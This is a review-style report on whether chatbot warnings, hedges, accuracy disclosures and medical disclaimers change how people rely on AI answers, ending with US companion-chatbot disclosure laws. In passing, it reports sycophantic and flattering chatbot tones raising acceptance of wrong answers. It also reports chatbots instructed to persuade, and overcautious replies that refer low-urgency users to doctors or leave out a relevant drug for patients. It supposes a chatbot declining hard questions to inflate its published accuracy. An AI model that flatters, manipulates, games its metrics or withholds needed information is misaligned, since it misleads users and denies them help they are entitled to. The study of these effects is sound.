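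Few experiments show why a warning worked or failed. All 18 studies listed in a review by Blanchard and colleagues examine reliance, but only six examine whether people checked the advice, and only two examine whether they doubted it. Providers need to know why a warning failed, because bolder type might help people who didn't notice the warning but would do nothing for people who looked for the error and couldn't find it.

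### Generic warnings

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the warning that ChatGPT itself displayed. The researchers had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They gave the article to groups of about 100 Americans and asked for their views on the subject.

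One group read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." after the article. The warning had no significant effect on their trust in AI-generated information or on how much the article influenced them. Another group read a 174-word explanation of why AI-generated text can be biased or false before they read the article. Their trust in AI fell, but the article influenced them about as much as it did people who had read no warning.

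In a second experiment, the researchers corrected the article's misleading content after people had read it. The correction reduced the content's influence, and the correction and explanation together removed it entirely. But a provider can correct only the claims it knows are false, and warnings are needed because providers cannot detect every hallucination.

Generic warnings worked somewhat better when they appeared in the reply. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people online and gave them two kinds of task: answering two difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimating from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and then answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers chose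 the advice at random from good and bad versions.

One group saw advice that ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and explained that the model might lack context. A second group saw the advice with the model's less certain words highlighted in red or pink. A third saw an argument for an answer but had to work out the answer themselves. A control group saw the advice without any of these changes.

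Overall, the three measures made people rely less on bad advice, but generally made them rely less on good advice too. The disclaimer did better on the LSAT questions. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The ratio is the share of right advice accepted divided by the share of wrong advice accepted, and a ratio of 1 means people cannot tell right advice from wrong. The last column applies the same shares to the earlier example, in which the chatbot is right on 85 of 100 questions and the user on half.

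| LSAT questions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Ratio | Total in the earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 74 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 77 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 69 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 72 |

The ratio rose in all three groups, but in the example only the disclaimer would leave the user better off. Half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, so participants had much more to gain from doubting it than someone using a fairly accurate chatbot would. A warning can help people tell good advice from bad and still lead them to get fewer questions right.

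The result for the disclaimer is encouraging but fragile. Its only statistically significant effect was the change in the ratio, and that was narrowly significant. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio with the control group's twelve times, across the three measures and several ways of scoring the estimates, and found no other significant improvement. They did not adjust for the number of tests, so this one could easily be luck. The disclaimer did not significantly raise the number of LSAT questions that people got right.

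In the jar task, people who saw the disclaimer moved less towards the advice on average. They adopted a bad estimate almost unchanged 21% of the time, compared with 32% in the control group. They also seemed to adopt fewer good estimates, though that difference could be due to chance, and the ratio did not significantly improve.

The researchers asked participants not to consult outside sources, so people who read "Remember to verify this information" could do little except think again. This may have made the disclaimer seem less effective than it would be in real life. On the other hand, everyone had already attempted the question and had their own answer to return to, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for an email address usually has nothing to compare it with.

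A similar disclaimer appeared to have a similar effect in a real course. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 199 computer science students at a Canadian university did a bonus assignment with a chatbot tutor. The first question was hard, and the tutor often gave poor advice. Students who revised their answers after consulting it lost an average of 0.1 marks out of 1, yet became more confident. The average loss was 0.05 marks for those whose tutor ended its replies with a caution and 0.14 for the others. This difference is just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), so it supports the LSAT result only weakly.

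The researchers also told some of the students in advance what the tutor was for and what it would refuse to do. These students expected more help from the tutor than the others did, and their opinion of it fell further after they used it. A disclosure can therefore raise expectations even when it includes restrictions. When asked what else they would have liked to know, many students mentioned the tutor's performance, including "statistics on its accuracy". One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility, which was reasonable because the student's instructor had supplied the tool.

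### Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them

The largest effect comes from a warning about manipulation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to change their minds. One experiment covered housing policy, and the other covered 15 topics from a national election survey. Before the conversation, some participants read that large language models "can sound confident and persuasive, but their responses aren't always accurate or balanced". The warning added that someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present only one side of an issue.

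People who read the warning changed their attitudes 48% less than those who did not, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The warning did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI. The results were almost the reverse in the trickle-down experiment, where a longer warning lowered trust in AI but not the article's influence.

The difference has several possible explanations. The warning about persuasion described what was about to happen, whereas the passage on trickle-down economics mostly explained how AI systems come to make errors. People may resist attempts to influence them more readily than they correct for an adviser's incompetence. Sample size also matters. When Orchinik and Rand pooled their results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced attitude change by about two points on a 100-point scale. An experiment with 100 people per group would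 probably have missed an effect that small.

In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. This does not show that specific warnings are no better than general ones, because even the general warning named the problem that participants were about to meet. The researchers did not test, on its own, a warning that the model can make mistakes, which would have been closer to the disclaimer under most chat boxes.

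The chatbot always had instructions to persuade, so the warning was justified every time. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it would also make people resist a chatbot that was correcting a false belief with good evidence. If the warning halves the share of good advice people accept as well as the share of advice they have reason to resist, it could do real damage, since chatbots have also talked people out of conspiracy theories.

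The result also doesn't show what a warning would do about sycophancy. The chatbot argued against most participants' existing views, and people are usually on guard when someone disagrees with them, whereas Bowen Wan was hearing what she hoped to hear. Making people suspicious of agreement is harder, and a separate experiment on sycophancy labels addresses that problem more directly.

### Describing where a system fails

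The best evidence for targeted warnings comes from work on image and text classifiers, which are much simpler than chatbots. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked 225 people to spot fake reviews or to classify satellite images or birds. One group worked alone, and a second had help from an AI that they believed was 90% accurate. A third group used the same AI but also saw notes on some items giving the AI's accuracy for that type of item. The notes appeared on 10 of the 30 items, which came from two types on which the AI performed much worse than usual.

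With the notes, people corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the items that carried one. They also tended to rely on the AI more for the items without a note, where it was more accurate. A generic warning cannot increase reliance on the more accurate answers, because it makes every answer look equally doubtful. In the earlier example, if the targeted warning also led the user to accept 85% of right advice instead of 80%, her total would rise from about 80 to about 82.

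Neither the notes nor the warning about persuasion significantly changed how much people said they trusted the AI. A provider that judged the notes by a trust survey would have concluded that they had no effect.

Blanchard and colleagues describe these notes as improving appropriate reliance across the three tasks, but Cabrera and colleagues more cautiously say that the benefit depended on whether people would have noticed the failure anyway and whether they could do better once they knew about it. Someone who has never studied birds gains little from learning that an AI confuses two species. Similarly, a tenant gains little from learning that a chatbot misreads housing law unless she can find out what the law is. This is a good reason to include a source of help with a warning, such as a database of real cases or a pharmacist's number.

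Cabrera and colleagues recommend that such descriptions be simple and tell people what to do. They also recommend that developers use them only for common or serious failures, so that people do not start to ignore them. A provider following this advice would have to choose a few weaknesses from a long list, which is roughly the judgment that legal tests of materiality require.

The increase in reliance on unmarked items is also a risk. In the experiment, the researchers knew where the AI performed badly and marked those items. A chatbot provider will have missed some weaknesses, and users may assume that an answer without a warning is safe. If a chatbot warned about drug doses but not tax deadlines, people might trust it more on tax than they do now, whether or not its tax answers were reliable. An incomplete set of warnings could then mislead users as a half-truth does. Providers could reduce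 this risk by stating which subjects they have tested.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to chatbots. Each group in the experiment had only 25 people for each task. Each item in a bird classification task also belongs to a known category, while a single question to a chatbot can involve medicine, law and a family dispute. Blanchard and colleagues report that no study in their review tested whether the same people scrutinise a high-risk subject more closely than a low-risk one. They call the evidence for targeted warnings promising but limited, which seems right.

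They found more support for making answers easier to check. In the research they reviewed, citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas an explanation alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. This is probably because a fluent explanation makes checking seem unnecessary, while a link helps the reader check. Unlike most warnings, sources are also useful when the answer is right.

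### People who always check and people who never do

Most generic warnings ask users to check the answer, but many people seem to decide whether to check an answer before they read it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could look anything up, and with their consent a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

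In a study by Yazan and colleagues, 82 participants consulted non-AI sources on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on some. The chatbot's accuracy had no measurable effect on whether participants checked other sources, but those who trusted chatbots more in general checked less often. The study did not test a warning, so it is unclear how many of the 63 would have checked if warned. The 82 were already doing what a generic warning is meant to encourage, and they would have saved time if they had known which answers were safe to accept.

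People who checked answers by opening more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, although those who consulted another AI tool were. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict, so the result probably understates how much an ordinary search helps. Still, it shows that "check important info" can be poor advice if users don't know which source to believe.

Participants were more likely to consult a source other than AI when they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot. Targeted warnings are meant to create this kind of doubt, but participants were not good at telling when it was justified. People who rated a question as hard for the chatbot rejected more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. A provider that has tested its model on the subject should be able to judge the difficulty better than participants did, which is an argument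 for disclosing the test results.

The half of participants whose chatbot used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" agreed with more of its wrong answers than participants with a neutral chatbot did. The provider chooses the chatbot's tone, so it could display a warning while using a style that makes the warning less effective.

### Disclosing quality so that people can choose

Information about accuracy may be more useful to someone choosing a product than to someone deciding whether to accept one answer. In *When Life Gives You AI*, a 2026 paper presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Erlei, Cau and colleagues tested this with 330 people in a simulated market. The experiment is based on economists' idea of a market for lemons, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones (the lemons). Participants made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications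 and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, and earned money for being right.

A good system was correct about 90% of the time, and a bad one, or "lemon", only about 15%. Some participants got no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy score, which was low for two thirds of the lemons but misleadingly high for the other third. The scores helped a great deal when there were few lemons but very little when there were many.

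| Lemons among the ten systems | Decisions handed to a lemon, without scores | Decisions handed to a lemon, with scores | Extra right answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The first two columns of percentages count only the decisions that people handed over. With nine lemons, three of the four high-scoring systems were lemons, so the score was a poor guide even for people who understood it. Workado's claim of 98% accuracy for its AI detector would have had much the same effect on a buyer. A disclosure rule needs to prevent providers from choosing a test that makes their product look good, or the products that most need a warning will have good scores.

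The accuracy scores changed which system people chose but not how often they used one. In the market with nine lemons, another group of 30 also saw a score for data quality, which let them identify the one good system with certainty. They handed over 57.7% of their decisions, more than people who saw no scores. But earlier research suggested that people get 50–60% of such decisions right by themselves, so nearly everyone should have handed over every decision to a system that is right 90% of the time. The group earned about a fifth less than it could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident or wanted to stay in control.

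This supports publishing a comparable error rate where subscribers choose a model, as AGCM's argument about competing chatbots would also suggest. It gives less reason to expect that showing the same figure under the chat box would lead people to accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Unlike most chatbot users, participants got immediate feedback on every decision, and they still learned little about how common the lemons were.

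### The case against mandated disclosure

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known general case against disclosure laws in their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that people ignore most disclosures, misunderstand many of those they read, and seldom use the rest to make better decisions. Each new notice also leaves people with less attention for the others. Lawmakers keep adding notices because disclosure looks helpful, costs the government little and offends almost nobody.

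The experiments partly support this. ChatGPT's own disclaimer had no measurable effect in the trickle-down experiment, and a trial with medical students also found no effect from it. But a warning about persuasion reduced attitude change, and notes on particular items improved people's decisions. Both were brief, and people read them just before they needed them.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's most serious objection, that people do not read disclosures, remains largely untested. Researchers pay participants to look at the screen, and Spearing and colleagues also kept each page up for a minimum time. If the warning about persuasion had appeared in an app and only a fifth of users had read it, attitude change would have fallen by about 10% overall instead of 48%, assuming those readers reacted as the participants did. None of these experiments followed people for months. Bo and colleagues warn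 that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect as users learn to skip it, and suggest that cautions which vary or appear only when errors are likely may stay effective longer.

Restaurant hygiene grades are probably the best counterexample to the general critique. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent grades led restaurants to improve their hygiene and more customers to choose those with better grades. A grade is a single letter or number from an inspector. Diners see it at the door, when they can still eat somewhere else, and can use it without knowing anything about food safety. Erlei and colleagues also cite evidence that mandatory nutrition labels shift demand by making unfavourable facts visible, whereas under voluntary schemes the makers of worse products often don't disclose them. They caution that results vary widely and come mostly from products that are simpler to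 regulate than AI.

Hygiene grades can also protect diners who never look at them, because the kitchen is cleaner for everyone. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's doubts about readers apply less to a disclosure that works this way. Suppose a published error rate led a provider to improve its chatbot from answering 85 of 100 questions correctly to answering 90. The user in the earlier example, who accepts 80% of all advice, would get 82 questions right instead of 78. She would gain more than she did from the targeted warning, without having to read anything.

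The provider might find it easier to raise its published accuracy by having the chatbot decline hard questions. Some American hospitals responded to mandatory report cards by selecting their patients, according to research that Erlei and colleagues cite. If the chatbot declined the ten hardest of 100 questions, on which it would have been right only half the time, it would be right on 80 of the 90 it answered, and its published accuracy would rise from 85% to 89%. The user would have to answer the other ten herself, and she would still get 78 of the 100 right.

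## Medical answers: warnings inside the reply

Someone asking a chatbot about a rash or a tablet is more likely to read a warning in the reply than an error rate published where people choose a model. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that by 2025 models' medical answers hardly ever included a disclaimer.

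### How often a reply contains a disclaimer

Sharma and colleagues collected 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines, 100 in each of five categories. They put each question three times to models that five companies released between 2022 and 2025. They then searched the replies for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count advice to see a doctor, because it does not describe the model's own limitations.

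On this strict definition, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Two of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never included one. The 2022 figure is unreliable because it comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its replies, probably accounts for most of the 2024 average, so the other models that year must have included very few.

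The researchers also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the share of these answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their own 2025 results for individual models average about 10%, so the decline is real but smaller than reported. Gemini 2.0 Flash still attached a disclaimer to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays.

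The differences between subjects matter more for the woman who takes lithium and asks about ibuprofen. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its replies about mental health, but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. She would almost certainly not have seen a disclaimer even in 2022.

### Who seems to be asking

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 short cases, most of them about psychiatric conditions such as depression or bulimia, and asked 41 models what treatment they would recommend. Of the 35,055 replies, 85% advised seeing a professional, and 11% said that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified.

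Each case came in three versions with much the same clinical facts. One read like a clinician's notes, one like a message from a worried relative, and one like a patient's hurried message with missing apostrophes. The models were far more cautious in answering the relative and patient versions than the clinician version.

| | Advises a professional: clinician asking | Advises a professional: patient asking | Not qualified: clinician asking | Not qualified: patient asking |
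|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 models (patients and relatives combined) | 66% | 95% | 6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 86% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 94% | 20% | 62% |
| Grok 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 16% | 50% |

Under the particular-patient test in *Montgomery*, a doctor must adjust a warning to the person receiving it. These models do a rough version of this without being told who is asking. But they can judge only from the text, so a patient who has read a lot about her illness and writes in abbreviations may get the reply meant for a psychiatrist. Some of the difference between the replies may also be unrelated to who was asking, because the clinician's version always named the diagnosis where there was one, while most of the others only described symptoms.

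The 85% figure is probably somewhat too high. A language model did the counting, and in a sample that people also checked, it found advice to see a professional in 85% of replies, while the human coders found it in 74%. Flathers and colleagues also queried the models directly, without the instructions and filters that a provider adds to its own chatbot, so users may see different replies.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

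The figures of 0.97% for 2025 and 11% for 2026 come from studies too different to show that disclaimers became somewhat more common. Both studies tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues found a disclaimer in 80.7% of its replies about mental health, while Flathers and colleagues found one in 12% of its replies to patients and 24% of those to relatives. The researchers may have used slightly different versions of the model, but most of this gap must come from the questions and the method of counting. One study used short queries from search engines, and the other described a case and asked for treatment.

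A third audit shows that the measured rate of warnings depends heavily on whether referrals to a professional count as warnings. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025 and graded the replies on a five-step scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice to get help. In 97% of replies, the models indicated that the person should consult a professional. Grok 3, which never included a disclaimer in the first study, gave explicit or urgent advice to see a professional in 89% of its replies in this one.

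Replies from the 2025 models therefore mostly no longer called the model unqualified, but they still advised people to see a doctor. The referral is probably more useful to most users than the disclaimer, since they can act on it. But it is a poor substitute as disclosure. A good doctor on the phone would also tell a patient to come in, so the advice gives the user no reason to doubt what she has just read about her dose.

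Either kind of caution would be more useful if it appeared when the answer was more likely to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested whether it does, using ten invented eye emergencies. Across the cases, how often DeepSeek R1's answers carried a disclaimer was almost uncorrelated with how often they were potentially harmful. The fixed line that DeepSeek promised Italy's competition authority has the same weakness, because whether it appears depends only on the subject.

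### The standard warning and medical students

None of these audits observed what people did after reading a reply. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard ChatGPT warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three ambiguous cases and chose between two diagnoses. The student then saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could switch. Some students saw "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." displayed prominently, and the others did not.

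Students with the warning switched 15.9% of the time and students without it 15.3%. The margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. Kiyak and colleagues think the students already gave ChatGPT's advice too little weight for a warning to reduce it further. The students gave it about half the weight that people gave to advisers in earlier research.

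That explanation is plausible, and it limits what the trial can show about other people. The students had medical training and had already settled on a diagnosis, while most people who ask a chatbot about a pain have no such training and have not settled on a diagnosis. Both diagnoses also fitted every case, so the trial could not show whether the warning helps people reject wrong advice.

### "I'm not sure, but"

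A reply can also be worded to express doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These were based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were correct. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was correct.

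| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Searched the web themselves | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% | – |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% | 3.25 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% | 3.36 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 2.91 |

People who saw "I'm not sure" agreed with the AI less and got significantly more questions right than people who saw no hedges. The impersonal wording changed both measures in the same direction, but those changes could be due to chance. This doesn't show that the first-person wording is better, because when Kim and colleagues compared the two groups directly, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy, only in how much people wanted to use the system.

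The last column suggests that a provider might hesitate to use the wording with the clearest benefit because it also made people less keen on the product. The group that never saw the AI still did best. This is not surprising, since the AI was wrong half the time, but it shows that the hedges did not fully undo the harm from its wrong answers.

Real chatbots are right more often than that, and whether a hedge helps depends heavily on their accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group.

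| Wording | Correct when the AI was right: unhedged, hedged | Correct when the AI was wrong: unhedged, hedged |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2%, 89.2% | 43.6%, 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8%, 83.1% | 32.8%, 48.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered the number of correct answers people gave by 3 per 100 when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 per 100 when the AI was wrong. Adding the hedge to 100 AI answers would therefore give users about 2.7 more correct answers if 50 of the AI's were right, but about 2.4 fewer if 95 were. The two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 74% of the time, or about 57% for an impersonal hedge. These figures are rough because they rest on small differences, but they suggest that a chatbot should express doubt only about its less reliable answers.

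Those break-even points count all mistakes equally. If following a wrong answer about a drug dose does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the first-person hedge is worth adding until the AI answers about 97% of questions correctly.

The exact phrase matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on a model's answer to a trivia question after different introductory phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the published figures are multiples of four, so probably only about 25 people judged each phrase. The gap between "pretty" and "fairly" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between doubt and certainty is too large to dismiss. In Kim's experiment, a full answer with links followed the hedge, which may be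 why most people still accepted the answer.

A developer can therefore considerably influence how much users rely on a model through its tone alone. A model that sounds certain when it is guessing also does more damage than a silent one, because users treat its tone as information. GPT-6.2 Astra, which usually guesses when it lacks an answer, would need to detect that it was guessing before it could use the right phrase.

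### Explaining the risks beforehand

A provider could explain the risks before the user asks anything, as Zhou and colleagues did with their cards on health information, instead of hedging each answer. The cards lowered trust (an average of 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 with only a generic disclaimer; *d* = −0.45) but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Explaining how language models work, as some cards also did, made no clear difference to trust or confidence.

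The cards reduced trust most among participants who understood AI least. Confidence rose only among those who already understood AI well, and it fell among people who dislike effortful thinking. A fall in confidence may help someone who was wrongly sure of her judgment. But the experiment did not measure any decisions, so its results cannot distinguish healthy doubt from confusion.

Participants' comments suggest some confusion. Many wrote that people should verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. One thought every risky example should simply have produced a warning to consult a real doctor.

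The effect of the cards also varied by task. After reading them, people leaned more towards web search for medical questions and for advice on living with an illness or impairment. Their preferences hardly changed for healthy living or for emotional companionship, the only task for which they consistently preferred a chatbot to web search. The cards were mostly about bad information and inappropriate answers, and people who want company may not be looking for information at all.

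### A model that does better without its user

Every warning so far concerns wrong answers, but Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a limitation that can remain even when the model can produce the right answer. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what might be wrong and what to do, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had to consult one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

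When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. These users did no better than the control group at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming a condition.

A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, partly because people left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more later in only seven of those. Even when the model mentioned the right condition, many people left it out of their final answer. On average, the models suggested just over two conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were barely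 better than chance at picking the correct ones.

The models also made mistakes. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Testers cannot detect this problem from an accuracy score, because they usually give the model the whole question. Bean and colleagues compared the models' scores on medical exam questions with the results of people using the models for the same conditions. In several cases, the models scored above 80% while the people scored below 20%. A provider that advertised the 94.9% would be reporting a real result that most users could not match. Such an advertisement looks rather like a half-truth under the FTC's older rules.

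The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so these figures are probably out of date. But testing a model is still different from testing the people who use it. If providers had to disclose accuracy on health questions, it would make sense to require them to report how accurate ordinary users are when using the model, alongside the model's own score.

"AI can make mistakes" would not have helped these participants much, since many of them caused the mistake by leaving something out. A more useful warning would tell users to list every symptom and medicine because the answer may be wrong without them. Better still, the chatbot could ask for this information itself. The lithium patient has already mentioned her medicine, but many people in her position would not think it relevant to a question about back pain.

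### Whether every medical reply should carry a warning

Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to be compulsory in all medical replies and to vary with how serious the question is. They argue that people can mistake a fluent, confident answer for a doctor's, and that this becomes more likely as models improve. In their results, models that read images more accurately included fewer disclaimers. A more accurate model arguably needs fewer warnings, but it also gives people less practice in noticing when it is wrong.

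Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, defends a similar duty for doctors who use AI. He thinks the risks they must sometimes disclose include a mismatch between the system's assumptions and the patient's situation. The ibuprofen answer is a good example, because the standard dose is based on the assumption that she takes nothing else. The case for disclosure is, if anything, stronger when a patient uses the system without a doctor.

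European law does not clearly require chatbots to include warnings in their medical answers. *Emerging shadow health systems* points out that a health chatbot not covered by medical device rules falls mainly under general consumer law, which protects people's economic interests more than public health. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, faced the same difficulty when it had to treat opening a free chatbot as a commercial decision in order to apply consumer law.

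A compulsory warning would have drawbacks, and the referrals that models already give show some of them. In the audit by Reis and colleagues, 77 of the 227 questions were of low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough to begin with. The four models gave 308 replies to those questions. Only 27 replies in the whole study did not recommend a professional, so at least 281 of the 308 (91%) recommended one. Some of these suggested a doctor only if the symptoms continued, which is sensible, but three of the four models mostly gave unconditional advice to see one.

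If even 1 in 100 of ChatGPT's weekly health users booked an appointment they did not need, that would be 2.3 million appointments a week. Most people probably don't follow advice to see a doctor so obediently, but a person who has ignored it for a rash and a sore knee may also ignore it for chest pain. The models reduce this risk somewhat by using more urgent language for more urgent cases, which a disclaimer with the same words in every reply could not do.

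Cautious replies can also leave out information a person needs. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked the models in general terms what they would recommend, the drug appeared in 92% of replies to clinicians, but only 36% of replies to relatives and 18% of replies to patients. Replies to patients and relatives that did mention it usually told them to see a prescriber. Caution is reasonable because the drug is a stimulant and carries serious risks for people with bulimia or anorexia, which a patient might mistake for binge eating, but patients who never hear of the drug can't ask their doctors about it.

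The harm from ignoring a chatbot depends on how much its correct answers would have helped. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones gave no significant improvement. A warning that made these students disregard all the explanations would therefore have done them little harm. It would do much more harm to someone who has no doctor nearby and asks a question that the chatbot answers well.

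Flathers and colleagues favor giving everyone cautious information and regularly auditing what the models recommend. They also consider two stricter policies. If models recommended no treatments, people would go back to web search, which has its own commercial distortions. If models gave details to clinicians and only a referral to everyone else, the product would have to know who is asking, and anyone can phrase a question as a doctor would.

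## Companion chatbots: required reminders and warning labels

Companion chatbots act as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. Developers decided for themselves how often to include disclaimers in medical answers, but they have less choice about what companion chatbots disclose. By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws requiring providers to tell at least some users of these products that they are not talking to a person. Some companies sell chatbots as companions, but people also come to use general assistants this way. Bowen Wan, for example, saw ChatGPT "as a friend".

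A companion chatbot is not a person, so it cannot care about its user or visit her when she is ill. It also tends to agree with her, which matters more than it would in a chat about tax because people tell companions about their quarrels and usually give only their own side. It may also be unsuitable for minors, who can become dependent on it, and for people in crisis, who may need help it cannot give. The notices that states require are almost entirely about the chatbot not being a person.

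### Which chatbots the laws cover

New York's 2025 law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, covers systems that simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes systems that a company primarily designs and markets for efficiency, research or technical help.

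California's definition depends more on what a chatbot can do. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, a companion chatbot gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity are exempt. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that this definition may cover multipurpose assistants. OpenAI could argue in New York that ChatGPT is mainly a productivity tool, but the word "only" would make that argument harder in California.

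*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Hawaii's law is also in force and that the other nine take effect in 2027. Five of the nine (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". More laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

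### What providers must tell users

New York's *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the provider to tell users, in speech or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The provider must give this notice at the beginning of an interaction, though this opening notice is required only once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Every user gets the notice, including adults who never believed they were talking to a human. *Section 1703 Enforcement* (New York State Senate, 2025) lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

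In California, a provider must tell an adult that a companion chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the provider knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the minor is talking to an AI. At least every three hours, it must also remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The provider must post a notice, visible to everyone, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

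An earlier version of the bill was closer to New York's law. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), the July 2025 text would have required a disclosure to adults as well as minors before any interaction and again every three hours.

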